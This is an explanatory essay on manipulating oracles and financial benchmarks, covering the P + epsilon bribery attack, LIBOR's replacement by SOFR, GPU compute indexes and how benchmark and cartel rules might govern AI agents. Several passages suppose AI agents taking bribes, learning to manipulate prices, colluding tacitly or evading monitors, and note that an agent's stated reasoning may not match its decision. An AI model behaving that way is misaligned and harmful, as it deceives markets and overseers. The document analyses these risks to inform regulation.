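Blockchain oracles face a similar problem, because a smart contract can't look up a temperature or an election result. In *SchellingCoin* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed letting users vote on the answer. Each voter first submits a hash, which commits the voter to an answer without revealing it, so voters can't copy one another. After the voters reveal their answers, the system sorts them and pays everyone whose answer falls between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Voters should tell the truth because it is the focal point, the answer each voter expects the others to give. To stop people from gaining influence through false identities, the system can weight votes by the size of each voter's deposit.

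Buterin saw that voters who also held contracts that depended on the answer could all misreport it slightly. If the true price is $100 and everybody expects the others to say $100.20, reporting $100.20 pays the most. He suggested rounding prices to two significant digits or defining the question so precisely that most honest answers would be identical.

Two later systems pay voters on similar principles. Augur is a prediction market whose token holders decide what happened. UMA settles disputes for other platforms, including Polymarket. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, and the answer stands unless someone else challenges it. If the dispute continues, UMA's token holders vote, and those in the minority lose a small part of their tokens to the majority.

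### A bribe that costs nothing

Early in 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Miller found a way to take over such a vote for free, which Buterin described in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). Suppose voters who match the majority earn $10 each and the others earn nothing. An attacker who wants a false answer to win promises $11 to everyone who votes for it and loses. If the false answer wins, the attacker pays nothing. Each voter then faces these payoffs:

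| | You vote truthfully | You vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| **Most others vote truthfully** | $10 | $11 (the bribe) |
| **Most others vote falsely** | $0 | $10 (the normal reward) |

With the bribe on offer, a voter earns more by voting falsely, whatever the others do. If all the voters follow their own interest, the false answer wins, the oracle pays them their normal rewards, and the attacker keeps its money. The attack is called P + epsilon because the bribe is the reward P plus a small extra amount.

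An attacker's promise of a bribe has to be credible, so the attacker can put the money in a smart contract that pays out automatically. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) describes working contracts that bribe Ethereum's validators, the participants who vote on which transactions count. One contract pays validators to leave, with an estimated best bribe of about $34,000 per validator.

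In 2014 Buterin thought a small attacker would fail in practice because people don't reason their way through such games. He also observed that Bitcoin had survived even though its miners could be bribed in the same way. AI agents that vote for profit might be more willing than people to take the bribe, particularly if their owners tell them to maximise earnings.

A defender who needs the true answer can respond with a bribe of its own, promising $11 to everyone who votes truthfully and loses. Each voter then earns $11 by voting against the majority and $10 by voting with it, so neither answer has a safe majority. One of the two bribers has to pay, and the attack is no longer free.

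### Deposits, appeals and splits

Larger deposits raise the sum that an attacker has to promise. Paul Sztorc, who designed an early voting oracle called Truthcoin, proposed that minority voters lose more of their deposits the closer the vote is, up to the whole deposit in a nearly even split. If 1,000 voters each deposit $1,000, the attacker has to promise each of them more than $1,010, or over $1 million in all. The attacker still gets the money back if the attack works, so the deposits stop only attackers who can't raise that much. Sztorc's rule also gives voters a reason to deceive the attacker. Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points* explains that honest voters earn most when the vote is close, so they gain by promising to join an attack and then voting truthfully.

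Appeals let later voters decide who was right. If each round of voting determines who gets paid for the round before, an attacker has to corrupt every later round too. Buterin found that corrupting thousands of rounds costs little more than corrupting one. If the attacker actually pays the bribes in one distant round, voters expect that round to be corrupt. Voters in the round before it then have a reason to vote the attacker's way, as do those in every earlier round.

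An oracle can also give voters something to lose by lying. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* notes that UMA pays its voters in a token that should lose value if people stop trusting UMA's answers. This deters voters who own many tokens more than those who own few. A voter with $1,000 of tokens who can gain $5,000 from a false answer still profits from giving it, even if the tokens become worthless.

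In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin proposed splitting the system when voters disagree. Any user who thinks a vote went wrong can raise the alarm by depositing 50 times the normal reward. The system then divides into two versions, each with its own currency and answer, and users choose which to keep using. With a normal reward of $10, as before, if most voters lie and users abandon the false version, the liars lose $100 each and an honest voter who raises the alarm gains $550. A single honest voter can therefore make lying unprofitable by exposing it. A false alarm costs the person who raises it $500.

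This depends on people outside the system recognising the truth. Programs that can't do this could use whichever version has the more valuable currency, since people will pay more for the version they trust. An attacker could push up the price of the false version's currency for a while, but the currency it bought would become nearly worthless once it stopped buying.

Splitting the oracle can't settle a contract paid in outside money. Buterin acknowledged that a system can split this way only if it doesn't control another system's assets. If the lab and the reseller disagree over $2,000, the two versions of the oracle can give different answers, but the money can't be copied.

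### The minerals vote

In March 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Bettors had traded about $7 million. Late that month UMA's voters settled the market as "Yes", although the two countries hadn't signed anything. They signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

Press reports at the time said one holder had cast about five million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its users' expectations and its own clarification of the question, but refused to refund the losers. Some users thought a large bettor had bought the outcome. Others blamed UMA's regular voters, saying they had ignored the clarification to collect rewards and avoid penalties.

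The reports didn't establish which explanation was right or show that anyone had paid a bribe. A holder with a quarter of the votes can't win alone, but voters who expect it to win have a reason to join it. Under UMA's rules, voters who had correctly said there was no deal lost tokens to those who had said there was one.

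## What did benchmark reform change, and does it carry over to AI agents?

When banks misreported LIBOR, no regulator supervised the rate, and many contracts had no workable fallback if it disappeared. Governments, regulators and banks spent the next eleven years dealing with both problems.

In July 2012, days after Barclays settled, the British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior FSA official, to review LIBOR. The Wheatley Review, published that September, recommended repairing the rate, since too many contracts depended on it for it to be replaced quickly. Wheatley wanted a regulator to supervise both the administrator and the banks, and a new criminal offence for manipulating the rate. He wanted the BBA to stop administering LIBOR and banks to support their submissions with records of real transactions. He also wanted to scrap the rates for currencies and loan lengths in which banks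 rarely borrowed.

The government accepted the plan. The number of published rates fell from 150 to 35 in 2013, and in 2014 the American company Intercontinental Exchange took over as administrator for £1, according to Medlin's *The Political Economy of LIBOR's Demise* (2025).

Wheatley also proposed publishing each bank's submission three months late. By then, a submission reveals little about the bank's current finances, so the bank has less reason to distort it, but researchers can still check it for signs of manipulation.

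In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a body of national market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. Six of their main ideas are relevant to AI agents:

- **Responsibility.** The administrator answers for the whole process, including any part it hands to another company.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The administrator has to identify conflicts and keep them from affecting the benchmark.
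- **Inputs.** Benchmarks should rest on arm's-length transactions, meaning deals between independent parties. Administrators should rank their inputs, usually with completed deals first, then offers that somebody could accept, then expert judgment.
- **Method.** The administrator publishes its method and explains any changes.
- **Audit.** The administrator keeps records for five years, and auditors check that it follows its own rules.
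- **Ending.** The administrator has a written plan for closing the benchmark and encourages users to put a substitute in their contracts.

### A rate computed from trades

LIBOR had difficulty meeting the standard for inputs because banks made so few of the loans it was supposed to measure. Large banks borrowed perhaps $1 billion a day in three-month loans, while contracts worth many trillions depended on the three-month rate. Duffie and Stein's policy groups proposed using a wider set of loans, including certificates of deposit that banks sell to investors. Duffie and Stein warned that the benchmark would then mix different kinds of loans and might no longer measure what traders want to hedge.

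In June 2017 a committee of large financial firms, convened by the Federal Reserve, chose a different kind of rate for dollar contracts, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. The New York Fed has published SOFR every business day since April 2018. Each day's figure is the volume-weighted median of the interest rates on the previous day's loans, meaning that half of the money was lent at lower rates and half at higher rates.

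These loans have recently totalled more than $2 trillion a day. If a manipulator added $100 billion of loans at an extremely high rate to $2 trillion of honest ones, the median would move only from the 50th to the 52.5th percentile of the honest loans. That change is usually very small because most lenders charge similar rates.

SOFR can still jump when nobody manipulates it. On 17 September 2019 it rose from 2.43% to 5.25% because cash was briefly scarce. The jump barely affected contracts that average the rate over 90 days, since it added about 2.82/90 = 0.03 percentage points to the average.

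### Why LIBOR lasted until 2023

Medlin argues that the United States wanted a rate it controlled, and that it could never have controlled LIBOR, even a repaired version. When senators asked in 2012 why regulators had let the rate continue, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, replied that the Fed had "no ability to change it" because a private British organisation ran it. Regulators fined nine banks about $9.2 billion between 2012 and 2018, and US authorities imposed two thirds of that although most of the banks were European. Medlin sees the fines as a way of making banks less willing to support LIBOR.

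Politics probably explains only part of why LIBOR was replaced. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK's FCA, said that banks were uncomfortable giving opinions about a market with so few loans, and that the regulator would stop pressing them to do so after 2021. Replacement was not the only possible outcome, since the euro area kept Euribor after reforming its method.

Traders had little reason to leave LIBOR before others did, as in the game with Index X and Index Y. Regulators helped by picking a date. On 26 July 2021, following a recommendation from a CFTC advisory group, dealers switched the swap prices they quoted one another from LIBOR to SOFR. Each dealer could expect the others to move that day, so none had to go first.

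Old contracts took longer to move off LIBOR. Regulators told banks to stop signing new dollar LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021, but kept the main dollar rates going until 30 June 2023 so that more existing contracts could expire first. Some contracts that ran past that date required a bank to ask other banks in London for quotes if LIBOR disappeared, but nobody could make those banks answer. Others used the last published LIBOR, which would have turned a floating rate into a fixed one. For many bonds, changing the rate required the consent of every holder.

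In March 2022 Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act to solve this. In contracts under US law that named no workable substitute, the act replaced LIBOR with a rate based on SOFR plus a fixed spread. For three-month LIBOR the spread is 0.26161 percentage points, the median gap between the two rates over the five years before March 2021. If a borrower had agreed to pay LIBOR plus 2% and the SOFR-based rate is 5%, the borrower now pays 7.26%. The act also protects the parties from lawsuits over the change.

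### What SOFR does not measure

LIBOR rose when lenders feared that banks might fail. SOFR doesn't, because lenders hold government bonds as security. In October 2008, three-month LIBOR was briefly 3.64 percentage points above a comparable rate with almost no credit risk. A bank that had lent $100 million at LIBOR would have earned that gap. With the fixed spread that is now added to SOFR, it would have earned only 0.26 points, or about $845,000 less over three months.

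The borrower saves the same amount, possibly when it most needs the money. Medlin cites an estimate that LIBOR's rise during the financial crisis brought banks as much as $30 billion in extra interest on business loans. But banks lost a hedge against their own rising costs, and everyone else lost a daily, if flawed, measure of stress in the banking system. Bloomberg tried to fill the gap with BSBY, a rate based on what banks actually paid to borrow. IOSCO warned in 2023 that, like LIBOR, such rates relied on thin markets, and Bloomberg closed BSBY in November 2024.

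Designers of reputation scores have to make a similar choice. A marketplace can verify that a seller finished 500 paid jobs much more easily than that the work was good. If it replaces star ratings with a count of finished jobs, the score becomes harder to fake but less useful to a buyer judging quality.

### Indexes of computing time

*The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) reported in September that major exchanges are pairing up with competing providers of GPU rental indexes. CME's partner, Silicon Data, publishes daily prices for chips including the H100 and its successor, the B200. Silicon Data collects data from cloud companies, data centres and private rentals and converts them to a standard hourly price, according to *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* (杨). In October, the blockchain project Injective launched an index of five Nvidia chips (Bulusu, 2026, *Injective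 launches ‘Super Intelligence Compute Index’ tracking GPU rentals*).

These indexes use inputs from different levels of IOSCO's ranking. Private rentals can be completed deals, which rank highest. The posted prices in CF Benchmarks' draft index are offers, which rank lower, and the surveys that SemiAnalysis blends into its index rank lower still.

US regulators have been slow to allow futures on these indexes. In August, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned why the review was taking so long when Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). In late October he was still hoping for approval (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By then the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to its questions about such contracts (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).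 Its review of two compute rental futures was due to run until 9 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). The same article describes a proposal for contracts on the price of inference, the use of AI models to produce answers.

Nobody can store computing time, as 杨 points out, and this limits who can counter price manipulation. If somebody pushes up the price of oil in June, traders who bought oil in May can sell it and bring the price back down. Traders can't save an unused GPU hour from May, so only providers with spare capacity in June can respond.

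### Six principles and the signals agents use

Making one organisation responsible works for any signal that a company runs. Arena's operator can correct its ranking and answer complaints about it. Nobody administers ERC-8004's registry of agent ratings, so responsibility falls on whoever wrote the program that chooses which reviewers to count, and a buyer may not know who that is. Tracing reliance on a signal is easier with agents than it was with people, because an agent can record which index it read, which version and when.

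Some conflicts of interest are also easier to control in software. Barclays' submitters worked alongside colleagues who wanted particular rates. A bank that used an AI agent to estimate its borrowing cost could keep its trading positions out of everything the agent reads, and an auditor could check this in a log. But the bank could still write twenty versions of the agent's instructions and keep the one whose estimates suited its traders. The log would contain no trading positions, so the auditor would also need to see the discarded versions. Administrators have conflicts too. Arena, for example, sells evaluations while ranking models that its customers may have built.

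A ranking of inputs carries over well in principle. A reputation score could put checked results first, ratings from paying customers second and all other ratings last. An evaluation could rely first on tasks that no developer has seen, then on public tests, and last on the judgments of other models. Establishing that the parties are independent is harder. LIBOR's administrator could visit sixteen banks and ask each to sign a code of conduct, but the rating registry on the Base blockchain had 3,073 reviewers, most of them with signs of a shared funder. A code of conduct does little to restrain people who can abandon their accounts, so a registry's administrator has to limit what groups of accounts can do, for example by capping their total weight.

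Publishing the method is more useful for automated signals than it was for LIBOR, because anyone can rerun a program on the same inputs and check the result. But it can also help attackers. LIBOR's formula was public, so traders knew exactly how far it was worth lowering a submission. The danger is greater in evaluations, because a developer can train the next model on whatever the administrator reveals. An administrator can publish its scoring rules but keep the questions secret until the test is over, as in the fresh-seed tests that Sarantinos proposes.

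Audits should benefit most from the use of AI agents. Barclays did not require its submitters to record their reasons, while an agent can automatically log every document it reads and every order it places. The log may still be unreliable if the agent's owner can edit it, and an agent's written reasoning may not be what determined its decision. An auditor who wants to test the agent also needs the exact model it used, which the developer may have withdrawn, so owners would have to keep a copy or arrange for the developer to do so.

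Plans for retiring a signal are more urgent for AI than they were in finance. LIBOR lasted 54 years, but AI evaluations can stop being useful much sooner. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, about a year and a half after the test appeared. An agent that sends coding jobs to whichever model leads the SWE-bench Verified ranking will keep doing so until someone changes its instructions.

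### A price index for AI answers

*The Graded Kilobyte* proposes fresh tests and an index for the price of inference. The index can serve as a test case. Veltisto is developing a commercial version, so Sarantinos has an interest in the idea's success. The market he describes doesn't exist yet.

Prices per token are hard to compare because models split text into tokens differently. Sarantinos would charge only for output, measured in kilobytes after compression with zstd, a free public program. A seller would earn little by repeating text, because repetition compresses well. A company he calls the expert would test the models and grade them on a scale where the best publicly available model scores 100. The index for a grade would be the volume-weighted average price per kilobyte across qualifying sellers.

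Suppose three sellers qualify for one grade:

| Seller | Kilobytes sold | Price per kilobyte |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 million | 2.0 cents |
| B | 3 million | 2.4 cents |
| C | 1 million | 3.0 cents |

The index is (12 + 7.2 + 3)/10 = 2.22 cents. Anyone with the sales records can recompute it, which is an improvement on LIBOR. Sarantinos blames LIBOR's failure on unaudited reports from interested parties and argues that verifiable receipts would solve the problem.

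But the index also depends on the grades, which can't be checked against receipts. If the expert decides that C no longer qualifies, the index falls to 19.2/9 = 2.13 cents without any change in prices. A trader with contracts on 100 million kilobytes would gain or lose about $87,000. New models can also change the grades. If a new model scores 10% higher than the old leader, a model at 97 drops to 97/1.1, or about 88, and contracts on grade 97 would then be based on different sellers.

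The expert would also have serious conflicts of interest. It would publish the index, buy inference from the sellers, resell it to customers and decide which seller handles each request. Sarantinos would forbid sellers to pay for their grades and forbid the expert to hold an uncovered position in its own index. Those are good rules, but the expert's choices would still set the weights, and early on the index would be the expert's own price list. If the expert moved a million kilobytes of work from A to C, the index would rise from 2.22 to 2.32 cents.

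He would also let AI developers grade their own models. He reasons that rival graders would expose favouritism, and that a developer who graded itself generously would distort an index its own contracts depend on. This deters the developer only if the distortion loses it money, and a developer whose contracts gain from the distortion has more reason to cheat.

Purchases near settlement are the other weak point. Sarantinos acknowledges that someone could buy large amounts at absurd prices, and suggests watching for unusual volume from parties that hold contracts. A seller could also move the index fairly cheaply by secretly buying from itself, although Sarantinos argues that fake trades can't move an average taken across the whole market. If C bought a million kilobytes of its own output at 6 cents, the index would rise to 28.2/11 = 2.56 cents. C would pay the $60,000 to itself and lose only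 the cost of generating the text and any commission. On contracts for 100 million kilobytes, it would gain about $344,000. IOSCO's requirement that parties be independent is meant to exclude such trades, but the expert would have to find out who owned the buyer.

Sarantinos expects existing law to cover most of this, since an expert whose index was used to settle contracts in Europe would become a regulated benchmark administrator. The European Union narrowed those rules in January 2026 to focus on heavily used benchmarks, so a small new index might not be covered.

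### Manipulation without a manipulator's intent

US law usually treats manipulation as something a person means to do. To prove that a trader manipulated a futures price, the CFTC generally has to show that the price was artificial and that the trader could influence it, caused it to be artificial and intended to do so. A separate rule against fraud also covers reckless deception. In an article described in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), the lawyer Joe Hall writes that the doctrine is "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market", which makes AI agents a direct threat to it.

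A program that learns to manipulate, like the one Shearer and Rauterberg trained, has no intent that a court would currently recognise, and its owner may not have intended manipulation either. *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, by Barr and colleagues, raises this problem. It is harder in criminal cases, because prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind. In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette ask whether the state of mind of the person behind a misbehaving agent can meet that requirement.

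Regulators have mostly said that existing law still applies. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", and CFTC staff told firms in December 2024 that they remained responsible for following its rules when they used AI. In February 2025 Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve warned that AI agents seeking profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation. In these statements, regulators told firms that they can't blame the software, but didn't explain how to prove intent when no person had any.

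A recent UK Supreme Court ruling on LIBOR held that a submission was false only if it did not express the submitter's real opinion. If a bank asks a model for a rate ten times and gets ten different answers, it is unclear which of them would be the bank's opinion.

One solution would be to treat owners as reckless if they give an agent a large position in a benchmark, tell it to maximise profit and don't test what it does. This fits current law fairly well where deception is involved, but owners who tested carefully and missed the problem would escape liability.

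European law already relies more on effects. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, trades that send misleading signals about a price can count as manipulation without proof of intent. The regulation also covers manipulating the calculation of a benchmark. Honest trades move prices too, as when a bank fills a client's order just before 4 pm, so the law leaves room for trades made for legitimate reasons.

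Another test is whether the trades would make sense without the contract. US energy regulators used this reasoning in 2013 when they accused Barclays of trading electricity at a loss to benefit its swaps. Barclays contested the case and settled in 2017. The test may be easier to apply to software, because an auditor can rerun an agent's decisions but not a human trader's. Suppose an agent loses $20,000 buying euros before 4 pm and gains $250,000 on a contract tied to the 4 pm rate. An auditor could run a saved copy of the agent many times on the same market data, with and without the contract. If the agent buys only when it has the contract, the contract explains the purchases, but if it buys either way to fill a client's order, hedging is the better explanation.

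The comparison would be imperfect because the simulated market relies on estimates of how other traders would have reacted. It would also show what caused the trades but not whether anyone intended manipulation, so legislators or courts would have to accept proof of cause as sufficient.

Someone also has to see both the trades and the contract, which may be on different exchanges. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose four layers of oversight: controls beside each model, controls across the firm, monitoring programs run by regulators, and independent auditors. The regulators' programs would collect anonymised records from many firms, so linking one firm's trades to its contracts would require a way to identify the owner when something looked wrong.

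### Borrowing from cartel law

Manipulators often collude, and AI agents may learn to do so without leaving a message that an investigator can find. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines how governments' methods against cartels might apply to AI. It covers penalties, rewards for informers, monitoring, market design and governance. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test the full set of proposals.

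A penalty could lower a learning agent's reward, take away some of its tools or ban it from a market. In a simulation by Chica and colleagues that the paper cites, collusion between pricing programs fell towards zero as the penalty for prices above the market average grew. Unlike the researchers, a regulator doesn't control what a company's agents learn from, so it would have to fine the company and leave it to change the training.

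Governments also offer immunity to the first cartel member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's version for pricing programs, which would guarantee the income of the first seller to cut its price if the others then tried to punish it by cutting theirs. In theory every seller rushes to cut first, prices become competitive and nobody has to pay the guarantee. The regulator would need to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, and agents might take turns colluding and claiming the guarantee.

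Idowu and colleagues identify several obstacles that affect most of these methods. Investigators may be unable to trace a high price to one agent or training decision. An owner can copy or slightly change a banned agent and re-enter it under a new name, so a ban has to apply to the owner. Agents may learn to avoid the patterns a monitor looks for. Harmful coordination is also hard to distinguish from useful coordination. The lab's and the reseller's agents benefit everyone when they choose the same reliable index, but two sellers that read the index and settle on the same high price do not.

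Benchmark reform and cartel policy can also conflict over how much to publish. In 2016 the European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing price increases they weren't committed to. Wheatley's three-month publication delay is a compromise. In the simulated market from earlier, a seller that undercut its rival gained about $7 a round until the rival responded, and a price war then cost it more than $11 a round. If prices change weekly and the rival learns of the cut after 13 weeks, the seller first gains about $91, enough to cover its losses from roughly eight rounds of price war. A rival that noticed its customers leaving would respond sooner, so the delay weakens collusion without preventing it.

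### Planning for a signal to fail

Administrators can limit how much depends on a weak signal. Borrowers who wanted to know their interest rate in advance got Term SOFR, which CME computes from prices of SOFR futures. The committee that chose SOFR recommended restricting the use of Term SOFR in derivatives, partly because heavy use could draw trading away from the futures it depends on. The lab and the reseller could limit their exposure by capping the payment at 50 cents an hour, or $5,000 on 10,000 hours. A manipulator could get around the cap by signing a hundred contracts, so an exchange would also need to limit each owner's total position.

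A second source helps if it is independent. Suppose three GPU indexes show $2.96, $3.00 and $3.40. The contract could use the median, $3.00, instead of the mean, $3.12, so that a manipulator would have to move two indexes to control the result. But if two indexes copy the same providers' posted prices, one set of false quotes may move both. The agents could also collect ten quotes themselves and refuse to settle automatically if the index differs from those quotes by more than 10%.

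Halts need careful design because somebody may profit from causing one. If only five providers remain in CF Benchmarks' draft GPU index, any one of them can freeze it at its old value by posting an absurd quote. The checks would exclude that quote, leaving too few to update the index. If the index freezes at $2.80 while the real price falls to $2.50, the reseller overpays the lab by $3,000 on their contract. Postponing settlement until the index has worked normally for several days would make a freeze less profitable.

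What an agent should do during a halt depends on its job. A lending agent could stop making new loans without selling anyone's collateral, and a purchasing agent could buy only what it needed that day. Idowu and colleagues would let human operators suspend agents or freeze the whole market. The operators need to know beforehand who can do this and for how long, since thousands of agents may act before people can meet to decide.

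A contract should also name a replacement and a way to convert to it. Suppose the median gap between the lab's index and a lower second index was 12 cents over the past year. The contract could switch to the second index plus 12 cents if the administrator closes the lab's index or a regulator declares it unreliable. A median over a year is hard to manipulate because someone would have to distort prices on a large share of the days to change it much. For an evaluation, the administrator could run the old and new tests on the same models for several months, so that buyers can see which new score corresponds to the old score they relied on.

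Smart contracts need this replacement clause from the start. Congress could rewrite thousands of LIBOR contracts with one law because people and courts carry out those contracts. A smart contract whose code nobody can change will keep reading the old index regardless of the law.
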